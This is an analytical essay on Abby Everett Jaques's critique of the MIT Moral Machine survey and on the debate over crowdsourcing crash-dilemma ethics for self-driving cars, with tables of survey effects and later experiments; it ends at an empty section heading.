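# Abby Everett Jaques's "Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster" and the critique of crowdsourced machine ethics

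## The Moral Machine and the proposal to automate its votes, 2016 to 2018

"Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster" is a ten-page paper that the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques presented in 2019 at We Robot, a conference on robotics, law and policy. It criticizes the Moral Machine, a website where researchers at the MIT Media Lab asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid killing someone. Millions of people answered. Jaques objects that the site asks about one car in one crash, when the real question is what rule a whole fleet should follow. To judge that objection, readers need to know what the site asked, what its makers found, and what they and others proposed to do with the answers.

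The site's dilemmas are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which one must choose between letting a runaway trolley kill several people and diverting it so that it kills one. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, trace the problem to the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 imagined the driver of a runaway tram with five men on the track ahead and one man on the only other track. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one. Foot wanted to know why the same people would not let a judge frame an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages. In 1976 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the puzzle its name and added a man on a footbridge who can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy stranger into its path. Most people think he may not push the stranger, even though one would again die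 and five would live. Foot and Thomson compared pairs of cases with the same number of deaths to find the principle that separates them, not to survey public opinion.

Psychologists later used the puzzle in experiments, changing one detail at a time and recording how people's judgments shifted. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the makers of the Moral Machine describe their site as an extension of that method, with the vehicle making the decision.

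### What the site asked

The site opened on 23 June 2016 as a companion to a research paper on self-driving cars and crashed half an hour later under the traffic. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, its two builders, Awad and Dsouza, recall that they modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it for sharing. The site reached the front page of Reddit twice that October, and YouTube celebrities filmed themselves playing it.

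Each dilemma starts with a self-driving car whose brakes have just failed. The screen shows two drawings, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, with the consequences of each. The visitor clicks on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Awad, Dsouza and colleagues give an example in the project's main report, *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

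Each Moral Machine session presented thirteen dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six attributes: species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. In every dilemma the software also varied three other attributes, for a total of nine: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The software could generate about 26 million combinations, so hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice. Every death was certain, and so was the car's identification of each character, such as whether it was an adult or a child. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically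 unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

The researchers deliberately gave no dilemma a harmless option, such as driving more slowly and stopping safely, because they wanted respondents to face the hard choice. Visitors noticed, and Awad and Dsouza quote one who wrote, "can anyone tell me why the car can't just stop". Visitors also could not ask for both groups to count equally. This is a forced choice, a question that offers only two outcomes, and Awad and colleagues use the term in their supplement. The closest a visitor could come to a neutral answer was to keep the car on course every time, whoever stood in front of it. But the analysis would count that habit as a preference for inaction, and could not distinguish a visitor who thought it wrong to compare people from one who disliked swerving.

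### What the answers showed

The researchers applied conjoint analysis to the clicks, a survey method that varies several attributes at once and estimates the effect of each. They reported each effect as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the difference one attribute, such as being young, makes to the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes.

For age the AMCE is 0.49. Take the dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one, and let *p* be the share in which respondents spare the younger group. One group survives each time, so they spare the older group in the remaining 1 − *p*. The effect is the difference between the two shares:

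*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 = 0.49, so *p* = 0.745.

Respondents therefore spared the younger characters over the older ones about 74.5% of the time. The age dilemmas set children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly.

The size of the effects depends on which dilemmas are included. The main results leave out dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as children against children. Awad and colleagues added a few of these late in the project, and expect that giving them equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species. An AMCE is also an average, so it doesn't show how opinion is divided. A value of 0.49 could mean that everyone spares the young three times out of four, or that three quarters of people always do and a quarter never do.

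The published analysis used 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The *Nature* article shows most of the nine effects as bars in a chart, and Paulo and colleagues write them out. The last column below applies the arithmetic just given for age.

| Attribute | Side that respondents favoured | AMCE | Approximate share of choices for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | People over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
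| Number | More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Age | Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Law | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Social status | Higher over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fitness | Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Sex | Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

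The three strongest preferences got the attention, but the status figure of 0.35 deserves some too. For status, the researchers kept only the dilemmas that set executives against homeless people, so the figure means that respondents let the homeless person die about two times in three. In a separate ranking that compared single characters with an ordinary adult, the criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat.

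Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young and people of high status was much weaker in Eastern countries and much stronger in Southern ones. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

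Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. The researchers suggest that daily encounters with inequality may influence people's moral preferences, or that a country's egalitarian norms may shape both its level of inequality and its people's preferences. If the first explanation is right, the site's results partly reflect the social order its visitors already live in.

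The visitors were self-selected. Of those who filled in an optional survey, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. This seems to have had a limited effect on the direction of the results. None of the nine preferences reversed when respondents were split by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion, and reweighting the American answers to match census data barely changed the strong preferences. The researchers acknowledge that reweighting cannot correct for whatever leads people to open such a quiz.

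### What the authors claimed for it

In a footnote to their supplement, Awad and colleagues reject valuing some humans above others and say they do not suggest that self-driving cars should discriminate by any of the site's categories. In the article, they write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and they warn policymakers not to treat a self-selected sample as the final word. In the accepted manuscript, they also hoped that the experiment would push governments to hold "inclusive public consultations", but that sentence is missing from the journal's version. Iyad Rahwan, who led the group, told MIT News in *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* that they wanted to engage the public and find out which factors people think are important.

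Elsewhere the article goes further. It says the three strongest preferences may be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", then softens this to topics that policymakers should consider. It argues that if ethicists agreed on a solution and citizens rejected it, the ethicists' work would be useless, because people would refuse the cars. It closes by welcoming machine ethics as a chance to decide as a community what is right, and then to "make sure that machines, unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences".

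These statements are compatible if a public debate comes between the survey and the software, with experts and legislators arguing over citizens' stated preferences and the machines programmed to follow the outcome. But the article barely explains how this debate should work, or on what grounds it might overrule a large majority. Its main reason for listening to the public is that people will not buy or tolerate cars whose ethics they dislike. That is a good reason to find out what people think, but it gives much less support for believing they are right.

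In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued rules that Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines on the subject. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, and the site's respondents agreed. Rule 9 leaves open whether a manufacturer may program cars to sacrifice the few for the many, but it bars any distinction by personal features such as age. Four of the site's nine attributes (age, sex, fitness and social status) are personal features, and respondents discriminated on all four.

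Awad and colleagues say that a government which refuses children special status must explain why and must expect a strong backlash when a car kills some, but they do not conclude that the commission erred. They are less careful with another of the commission's guidelines, that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people uninvolved in them. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and Awad and colleagues take this to limit how far the German guideline generalises. A survey can show that a rule would be unpopular in another country, but not whether it would be wrong there.

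### Automating the vote

A year before the *Nature* article, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed a bolder use of the data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argue that engineers have no correct specification to follow, because philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without settling them, and they propose letting society vote instead. There is no time to hold a vote before a crash, so the system uses statistical models to predict how people would vote. This method, a form of preference aggregation (combining many people's choices into one decision), has four steps.

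**Collect.** People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, about 14 each.

**Learn.** For each voter, the researchers fit a weight for each of 23 features of an outcome: the number of each of the twenty characters, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The model assumes that people choose with some randomness. The probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.8 gives 79%, and 2.2 gives almost 99%. The fitted weights are those that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

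In the summarising step, the researchers average the 1.3 million lists into one. They do this in advance because a car could not consult a million models in an emergency.

**Aggregate.** In the emergency, the car's software scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

An invented example shows what the averaging does. A car can spare either one child or two elderly people, and there are three voters.

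| | Weight on a child | Weight on an elderly person | Score for sparing the child | Score for sparing the two elderly people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Voter 3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The averaged weights favour the child, 1.6 to 1.4, although two of the three voters would rather save the elderly pair. Voter 3's lopsided preference decides the outcome. Yet a large weight measures only how predictably someone chooses. Noothigattu and colleagues make a related point about a rival method: if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

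Different voting rules often produce different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters in their model. The outcome with the highest average score is always among the winners under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never counts added support against an outcome. Most familiar rules qualify, including plurality and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. However, the theorem applies to the summary model, which the researchers build in the third step by replacing a million voters with one average voter. The contestable choice, how to weigh people who disagree, is made in that step.

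To check that step, they ran 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the summary's pick with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voter models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and in 95.1% of those with ten. The invented example would count as a miss, because averaging the three voters' probabilities gives the elderly pair about 53% support. So averaging loses little, which is a real technical result, but the 98.2% measures only agreement between models. It does not measure whether the picks are morally right, or even whether the 1.3 million people would endorse them. The researchers say they do not know what those people would choose collectively. In a simulation with invented voters, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct collective choice 84.3% of the time, and Moral Machine visitors had supplied fewer than half as many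 comparisons per person.

They also acknowledge that visitors may be badly informed or careless, though they expect much of that noise to cancel out. Averaging does not remove a prejudice that most people share, because it cancels only errors that differ from person to person. The researchers report better conditions in a project with a Pittsburgh food charity, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the problem at first hand. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

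Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan were among the 2017 paper's authors, which complicates the disclaimers of 2018. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza write that they were not prescribing the use of the data to train real cars. Yet they had helped to build a working system from it, and the 2017 paper calls that system's decisions arguably "credible". The paper does present the system as a proof of concept, with the vote used only after every technical means of avoiding the dilemma and any legal constraint that might settle it have failed.

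The condition gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the law adopts Rule 9, and a car must hit either a boy or an old man. A ban on weighing age does not settle which way the car should turn, so the procedure, read literally, would decide the case by the averaged weights, which include one for boys and another for elderly men. To honour the rule, someone would have to remove those features from the model beforehand. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help to determine "who lives and who dies", but leave the question open.

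## Jaques's 2019 argument that a program is a policy and the survey asks the wrong question

Jaques thinks a better vote would not settle the question that Noothigattu and colleagues left open, because any vote about a single crash is about the wrong thing. In 2019 she was a postdoctoral associate in philosophy at MIT, where she had finished her doctorate the year before with *Knowing and doing, well and good*, a thesis on intentional action and knowledge. The We Robot conference's *Presenters* page describes her as a teacher of bioethics and the ethics of technology, and as the ethics lead of the MIT Quest for Intelligence, an AI research programme.

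We Robot's organisers post the papers online a month ahead, and at the conference a discussant, not the author, presents each one with a summary and analysis. The author replies briefly, and the audience discusses the paper for the rest of the session. We Robot's *Program* (2018) lists Jaques's session for the afternoon of Saturday 13 April 2019, with Jason Millar as discussant. Millar, a former engineer who taught at the University of Ottawa, had written about ethics settings for self-driving cars.

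The title comes from the survey's results, which Jaques calls "morally monstrous" in her abstract. She also says there that she will trace several kinds of worry to a few errors of method. After going through the other errors in the paper, she concentrates on the one she considers deepest.

### The objections she accepts but calls secondary

Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, takes it as clear that the survey's results are morally wrong and many of them repugnant. Nobody should program a car to spare the rich and target the poor. She asks where the mistake came from.

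Engineers who build self-driving cars had already made two complaints about the Moral Machine, and Jaques cites a 2018 World Economic Forum article by Karl Iagnemma for them. The engineers said that crashes with a choice of victims are extremely rare, so the site draws attention away from situations that cars will face far more often. They also said that talk of cars choosing whom to kill may frighten people off a technology that should make roads safer overall.

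A third complaint is that the survey records what people say they prefer, which does not show what they ought to prefer. Jaques points out that the US Constitution protects minorities because majorities can be wrong. She says that she endorses all three complaints but that none of them captures the central problem. Having a panel of wise ethicists answer the thirteen dilemmas in place of the public would resolve the complaint about majorities. It would not resolve her main objection, because the panel would still be answering questions about one car in one crash.

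### Labels without moral content

Jaques first criticizes how the site treats its characters. As she describes it, the site ranks people by "social value", with doctors at the top, business people just below, people without a label in the middle, homeless people near the bottom and criminals last. She offers counterexamples at almost every level. Larry Nassar, who molested hundreds of young gymnasts, was a doctor. Many homeless people are combat veterans. "Criminal" covers both a neo-Nazi mass shooter and someone convicted of using marijuana. She also sees no reason to place any business person above every teacher.

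Jaques argues that better labels would not help, because nobody can calculate a person's social value. She adapts a case from "Consequentialism and cluelessness", a 2000 article by the philosopher James Lenman. (Consequentialism is the view that the results of an act make it right or wrong.) In her version, a car spares a kind young doctor who goes on to save many lives, but one of her patients becomes a second Hitler. If only results matter, it would have been better if the doctor had died. To calculate anyone's value in this sense, one would have to follow every causal chain they take part in until the heat death of the universe, which no computer could do.

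This argument proves more than Jaques needs. One of five pedestrians might also turn out to be a tyrant, so the same ignorance would count against preferring five lives to one. A consequentialist can also reply that unknown remote effects are as likely to be good as bad, so the doctor's foreseeable good work is still a reason to spare her. Jaques has a stronger premise, which she states in a single sentence, that persons are moral equals. She treats this as a minimum requirement for any moral or political theory and cites Will Kymlicka's *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (1990). If it is right, sorting people by social value would be wrong even if someone could calculate that value.

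Jaques's practical objection is that social value is invisible. Some cancer researchers dress like homeless people, and some serial killers wear Savile Row suits. People are bad at judging others by their looks, and she sees no reason to think that cars could do it at all. The objection is strong against choosing by status or profession but weaker against choosing by age or number, because a camera can count pedestrians and can often tell a child from an adult.

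Jaques also objects to the forced choice. Visitors who see a large woman on one side and a fit man on the other, and must click on one of them, will base their choice on whatever difference the drawing shows. Jaques writes that this choice is at best arbitrary and more probably expresses a bias. She still holds the designers responsible, even though the bias was already there, because they suggested that fitness or homelessness matters by picking those features, making them conspicuous and leaving out anything else a person might reason with.

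Jaques overstates how few grounds visitors had for choosing, since they could ignore status and follow another rule, such as never swerving. But the survey had no option for saying that the two groups counted equally, and later experiments tested how much that omission matters.

### "It's a policy"

Jaques next supposes that the irrelevant and invisible features are removed from the site, so that users choose only whether the car should hit a pedestrian on a crossing or swerve into a bystander. She thinks it would still go wrong, because an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy". A driver who swerves decides once, but a company that installs a program decides for every car that runs it, each time the situation comes up. An answer that is fine for the driver may therefore be a bad rule for the fleet. Finding out requires asking what pattern of advantage and disadvantage the rule would create,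 which is what she means by structural analysis.

The survey's figures can illustrate how much changes between the two levels, although Jaques does not use them this way. Respondents spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time. If 1,000 crashes each had to kill either a younger or an older person, and human drivers acted on those preferences, about 745 of the dead would be older people and 255 younger. If every car instead followed the majority's choice as a fixed rule, all 1,000 of the dead would be older people, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

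Jaques supports her argument by quoting the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's 2012 article "Epistemic justice as a virtue of social institutions". Anderson argues that a series of transactions can start from a just position and satisfy the local criteria of justice at every step, yet have cumulative effects that "may be disastrous". A structural theory therefore applies to the whole system of rules, and limits which rules are permissible in order to control those effects. Jaques names John Rawls's theory of justice as the model. Housing is an example, though not one Jaques uses. One landlord may reasonably prefer the applicant with the highest income, but if every landlord does the same, the poorest applicants have nowhere to live, even though no single landlord has treated them unjustly.

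Jaques draws a stronger thesis from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). Garfinkel argues that an account that looks only at individual transactions can never adequately explain a social phenomenon, because the features of individuals depend on one another. What one person prefers depends partly on what others prefer, and adding up separate answers leaves that dependence out. Jaques calls this mistake methodological individualism, which means explaining or judging social matters only in terms of individuals and their separate choices. She credits a long tradition of feminist philosophy and social science with exposing it. The thesis fits well with one survey result, the link Awad and colleagues found between a country's economic inequality and its respondents' preference for high-status characters.

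Jaques's argument requires a claim about justice. Garfinkel's thesis is about explanation, and someone could accept it and still judge each crash on its own merits. Anderson's thesis is about justice, but Anderson says only that just transactions *may* add up to a disaster. Jaques's claim that the site's questions guarantee wrong answers does not follow. An answer about one crash can also make a good rule. Sparing people before pets probably does, but Jaques never applies her test to that preference or to the preference for saving more lives, the two strongest in the survey. A safer conclusion is that the answers do not show which preferences would make good rules.

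### Three rules and their effects

Jaques's first example is a car that must hit either a baby in a stroller or an elderly person. Many people would spare the baby. She asks them to picture a supermarket car park in which every car follows that rule. Children dart about, knowing that no car will hit them, while the cars swerve around them and run over elderly people. Elderly people would lose access to public space, although they have as much right to go shopping as anyone else. She thinks this is enough to rule out age, wealth and fitness as grounds for the choice. The scene requires cars to face such choices constantly, which is hard to reconcile with her agreement that they are rare.

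In the second example, people change their behaviour because of the rule. Suppose cars always avoid pedestrians in the road, even if they must swerve onto the pavement. That could look reasonable in a single crash, but once every car does it, the pavement becomes the dangerous place and sensible pedestrians walk in the road. Visitors to the Moral Machine never meet this problem because the drawing fixes where everyone is standing.

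Jaques objects to the obvious repair of protecting only pedestrians who cross legally, because as a policy it amounts to the death penalty for jaywalking. In places like Manhattan, traffic can be so dense that people who never jaywalk may never get across, and she adds that, according to historians, carmakers invented the idea of jaywalking. Even if it is a real offence, she argues, people do not deserve to die for small wrongs. She writes that nobody deserves to die in a traffic accident, so there will be no way to calculate who does.

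Of the three examples, the jaywalking one depends least on structural analysis, because a single driver who aimed at a man for jaywalking would seem just as harsh. Jaques also does not discuss the best defence of the rule, which does not depend on whether the jaywalker deserves to be hit. A supporter can say that if the car must hit somebody, the danger should fall on the person who stepped into the road against the signal rather than on a bystander who took no risk.

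Jaques proposes avoiding the choice wherever possible. Cities can install guardrails, provide enough well-placed crossings and keep the sightlines around them clear, so that fewer cars detect a pedestrian too late to stop. For the remaining cases, she suggests that the right rule might leave the outcome to chance, since it seems unfair to legislate winners and losers where so much depends on luck.

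In the 1,000 imaginary crashes, a coin toss would kill about 500 people from each age group. If a car must instead hit either one person or five, a coin toss would kill three people on average (½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3), while always hitting the single person would kill one. Jaques does not say whether chance should decide that case too.

Jaques admits that hard choices will remain and that structural analysis will not always make the right answer immediate or easy. She claims that it "enables the necessary thinking" and reminds people how much of the street is under their control. That is a fair claim, but Anderson describes a structural theory as one that supplies criteria for judging rules, and Jaques does not supply them. She mentions Rawls in a footnote and then relies on verdicts about shoppers and jaywalkers that most readers will share. If two rules each disadvantage a different group, asking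 what kind of world each would create does not settle which world is better.

### Did anyone hold the view she attacks?

Jaques describes some of the site imprecisely. She lists pregnancy as one of its variables and includes doctors and criminals in her ranking of social value. Awad and colleagues state that doctors, criminals and pregnant women were additional characters outside the nine attributes, included mostly to make the dilemmas less repetitive. They call the relevant attribute social status and measured it with executives and homeless people.

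The phrase "social value" does seem to come from the site, though. Mukherjee's page of personal notes, *Moral Machine Project*, lists a "social value preference" among the things the site measured. The slips do little harm to Jaques's argument, because being an executive is no better a sign of moral worth than being a doctor, and visitors saw all the characters, whichever ones the researchers later analysed.

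She also describes the site's question as what *I* would do if I had to choose between swerving and going straight. Visitors were asked what the self-driving car should do, which they could read as a question about all such cars. But the drawing showed only one car and one set of victims, with nothing to prompt visitors to think beyond that case.

A more serious charge is that Jaques attacks a position nobody held. She writes that the project in essence seeks to crowdsource guidelines for programming cars, but its authors had said they were not proposing to set the rules by opinion poll. Awad took the same position in a talk. When an audience member said that the dilemmas seemed contrived and that the cars should just drive slower, he agreed and said the point was to stimulate discussion, according to the live notes in Joho the Blog's *Perception of Moral Judgment Made by Machines*.

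The charge is only partly accurate as history. Jaques's best evidence would have been the 2017 voting-based system, which three of the same researchers helped build, but she does not cite it.

The charge also misses her main argument, which is that the survey asks the wrong question, however its answers are used. Even a transport ministry that treats the survey as one input among many has to choose a rule for all cars, while the survey measures what people think one car should do. Awad and colleagues come close to this point in their introduction. They write that people must agree beforehand on how cars should resolve these dilemmas, however rare they are, and such an agreement is a policy. They also mention the more common situations in which harm is only possible and cars must divide the risk among road users, but their survey presents single crashes in which every death is certain.

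If the project was meant to start a conversation, that part of its defence holds up, because a badly framed question can still start a good one. Jaques's paper came out of that conversation. Jaques calls the project a good-faith effort, but she believes that publication in *Nature* and viral success have let its framing take over the discussion of self-driving cars. She may be right, though the only evidence she offers is the publicity itself.

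### The reception and the planned game

In *Math, monsters, and metaphors*, a column about the We Robot conference, Grossman (2019) reports near-universal agreement among the audience that the trolley problem should be dropped. "I've been longing for the trolley problem to die," said the robotics researcher Robin Murphy. Jaques was milder, saying that philosophers must take responsibility for what happens "when we leave our tools lying around".

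The column includes nothing from Millar or any defender of the survey, so it shows little about how the argument stood up to questions. It also shows how easily people mistake Jaques's thesis. Grossman presents the car park example as what would happen if cars followed "the mandate of the popular vote", but the result would be the same whoever had chosen the rule.

At the end of the paper, Jaques asks whether a game could make structural questions as much fun as the Moral Machine, and writes that she is working on it. It is unclear whether she released one. Connecticut Public's *Solving The Tech Industry's Ethics Problem Could Start In The Classroom* (May 2019) describes a game she ran in her MIT course, in which thirty students had to agree on how to share a paper bag of treats before they knew what was in it. After considering a dozen ideas, they voted to give each student a random number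 and have everyone pick an item according to it. The bag turned out to hold assorted baked goods, and one student asked who was vegan.

"Our system didn't protect a certain important minority," Jaques said. The students had chosen their rule by vote and left the order to chance, but the system could still leave some of them with nothing they could eat. This is a reason for caution about her own suggestion about chance, as well as about majority rule. A later biography, Stanford University's *Abby Jaques / Political Theory Workshop*, mentions a new method of teaching ethics to engineers and research on artificial agents, but it doesn't mention a game.

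## Replies and experiments since 2019: what changes when the question changes

On 15 April 2019, two days after Jaques's session at We Robot, the psychologists Bigman and Gray at the University of North Carolina collected data for an experiment that tested her complaint about the forced choice. Their paper, *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), does not cite her. They suspected that the Moral Machine had found a preference for unequal treatment because it gave visitors no way to choose anything else.

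### Adding a third answer

For their main study, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people from panels built to resemble the American and British populations, then dropped 647 who failed attention checks. The remaining 2,352 answered eight questions about how engineers should program self-driving cars, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 1,129 of them to choose between two options per question, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 also had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

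When people had to choose between two groups, they leaned the same way as the Moral Machine's visitors, and 87.7% saved women over men. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted cars to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted the same for children and elderly people. The number of lives was the only factor on which most people still favored one group, the larger one.

Both surveys found a preference for sparing women, but it was much stronger in Bigman and Gray's survey (87.7%) than on the site (roughly 56%). A likely reason is that Bigman and Gray asked about sex alone, while the site's dilemmas gave visitors other grounds for choosing.

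One worry about the third option was that it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). A smaller majority, 61.1%, chose it for age, according to *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of a book on these dilemmas by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. But 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

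Hölzer also thinks that Paulo and Kirchmair misread the second study's result on the number of lives. On his reading of the supplementary tables, 81.6% chose equal treatment and only 17.9% wanted to save more people. That is hard to accept, because Bigman and Gray write that only the result on lawfulness differed substantially from the main study, where most people wanted to save the larger group.

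The third study comes closest to the policy question that Jaques wanted people to ask. Bigman and Gray described two self-driving cars to 993 Americans and asked which one should be allowed on the road. One car weighed only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it had to swerve. The other also weighed age, sex and status, and 89.9% chose the car that ignored them. But the choice was crude because it bundled the personal features together, so someone who would favour children but not executives had no option that matched their view.

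These results strongly support Jaques's claim that the forced choice draws out biases that people would not want in a car. Bigman and Gray argue that if the site had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

The results give less support to her explanation. Jaques holds that thinking about a single crash tempts people to sacrifice the elderly person for the baby. But Bigman and Gray's two-option group was answering general questions about programming, and it still favoured the same groups as the site's visitors. Asking about a rule instead of a crash seems to have changed the answers little, whereas adding an option changed them a great deal. Jaques could reply that a general question is not yet structural analysis, since nobody asked these people to picture a town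 where every car followed the rule, but it would take another experiment to test that.

### The reply and the sliders

The Moral Machine's makers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, answered in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They argue that "treat equally" was attractive partly because of its wording, and that an equally accurate version would say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that the more neutral wording in the second study lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that drop may be due to the different sample, and majorities still chose equality on sex, fitness and status.

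They also had their own unpublished data. After the thirteen dilemmas, visitors to the site could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors who wanted cars to treat the two equally could leave it in the middle. The researchers report the final positions for 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

The most common slider positions favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and legal crossers over jaywalkers. The midpoint was the most common position for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, where the site had found only weak preferences. The slider and dilemma results differed clearly only on social status. People had favoured executives over the homeless in the dilemmas, but they asked for equal treatment on the slider.

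However, the software started each slider at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. A visitor who had mostly spared the young would find the age slider already set towards the young, and people often adjust too little from a starting point set for them. Awad and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting only the sliders that people had moved, and the pattern held. That helps, but a visitor who moved the age slider halfway back to the middle would still count as favouring the young.

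The starting positions make the status result more convincing, because people overrode an estimate based on their own clicks. Awad and colleagues suggest that the clicks may reflect an implicit bias, and that people would probably be unhappy if anyone acted on it. The 2017 voting system learned its weights from clicks of this kind.

The findings on age are still mixed. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted young and old treated equally, while the slider users favoured the young. Jaques thinks age should not count, but she could not use either result to prove it, because she denies that majorities decide such questions.

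### Two programs that each kill twenty people

Also in March 2020, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered seven criticisms of their project in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*. Critics had said that the public is too naive to consult, the dilemmas are too simple and too improbable, and it is too early to regulate. They had also said that people's answers do not predict how they would act, and that the debate distracts engineers and frightens customers.

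Some of the answers are good. They reply to the complaint about real behaviour that nobody wants a car to copy a panicking driver's reflexes, so the right thing to measure is what people think best on reflection. They agree, on the complaint about naivety, that experts should make the rules, but say that experts who overrule the public need to know what the public thinks.

They report that their own tests found no sign that the dilemmas put people off self-driving cars. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that the project has created needless resistance by making rare dilemmas prominent, but they don't measure that resistance. They answer the defence that the site was only meant to start a conversation better than most critics do, because they cite the 2017 voting system.

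Furey and Hill also describe a car that cannot stop and must hit one of two vehicles. The passenger in one wears a seat belt and would be more likely to survive. A program that maximized survivors would steer toward that passenger's vehicle, and so penalize people for buckling up. Like Jaques's pavement example, this is an argument about policy, because a choice that looks sensible in one crash creates a bad incentive when it becomes a rule.

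None of the seven criticisms is Jaques's main one, about rules for a whole fleet. But Awad and colleagues come close to it when they discuss improbability. Even if a car almost never has to choose a victim, they write, it divides small risks among road users all the time. A car in the middle lane with a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other has to decide how much room to give each. Over millions of miles those decisions add up to deaths, and the question of how to divide them is the statistical trolley problem. They illustrate it with two programs:

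| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs save 80 lives, so they cannot be ranked by the number of deaths. Switching from A to B would save 14 passengers and kill 14 more cyclists. Compared with conventional cars, A reduces passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%. B almost eliminates passenger deaths but reduces cyclist deaths by only 5%, so nearly all of the benefit goes to the people in the cars.

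Here Awad and colleagues concede much of what Jaques says. The difference between A and B is a pattern of advantage and disadvantage that no single crash would reveal. They accept that answers to the site's dilemmas do not solve this statistical problem, and they add in a footnote that the answers alone are not enough to guide the programming of cars. They did not need Jaques to point out the statistical problem, for which they cite two works that predate her talk, a 2016 article by Goodall and Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), which appeared the month before it.

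They still maintain that the statistical version involves the same trade-offs as the single crash, and that the survey is therefore a useful starting point. One reason to doubt this is that risk brings in a choice between how likely a crash is and how bad it would be, as Krügel and Uhl (2024) observe in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Anyone who counts lives will prefer one certain death to two. The choice is less obvious between a one-in-two chance that one person dies and a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), but the second is more likely to end with no deaths.

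People also change their behavior in response to the rule. If program B frightened many cyclists into giving up cycling, fewer would die. The table would then show an improvement, even though cyclists had lost the use of the road, which is the kind of loss Jaques describes in her car park example.

### How often would the rule apply?

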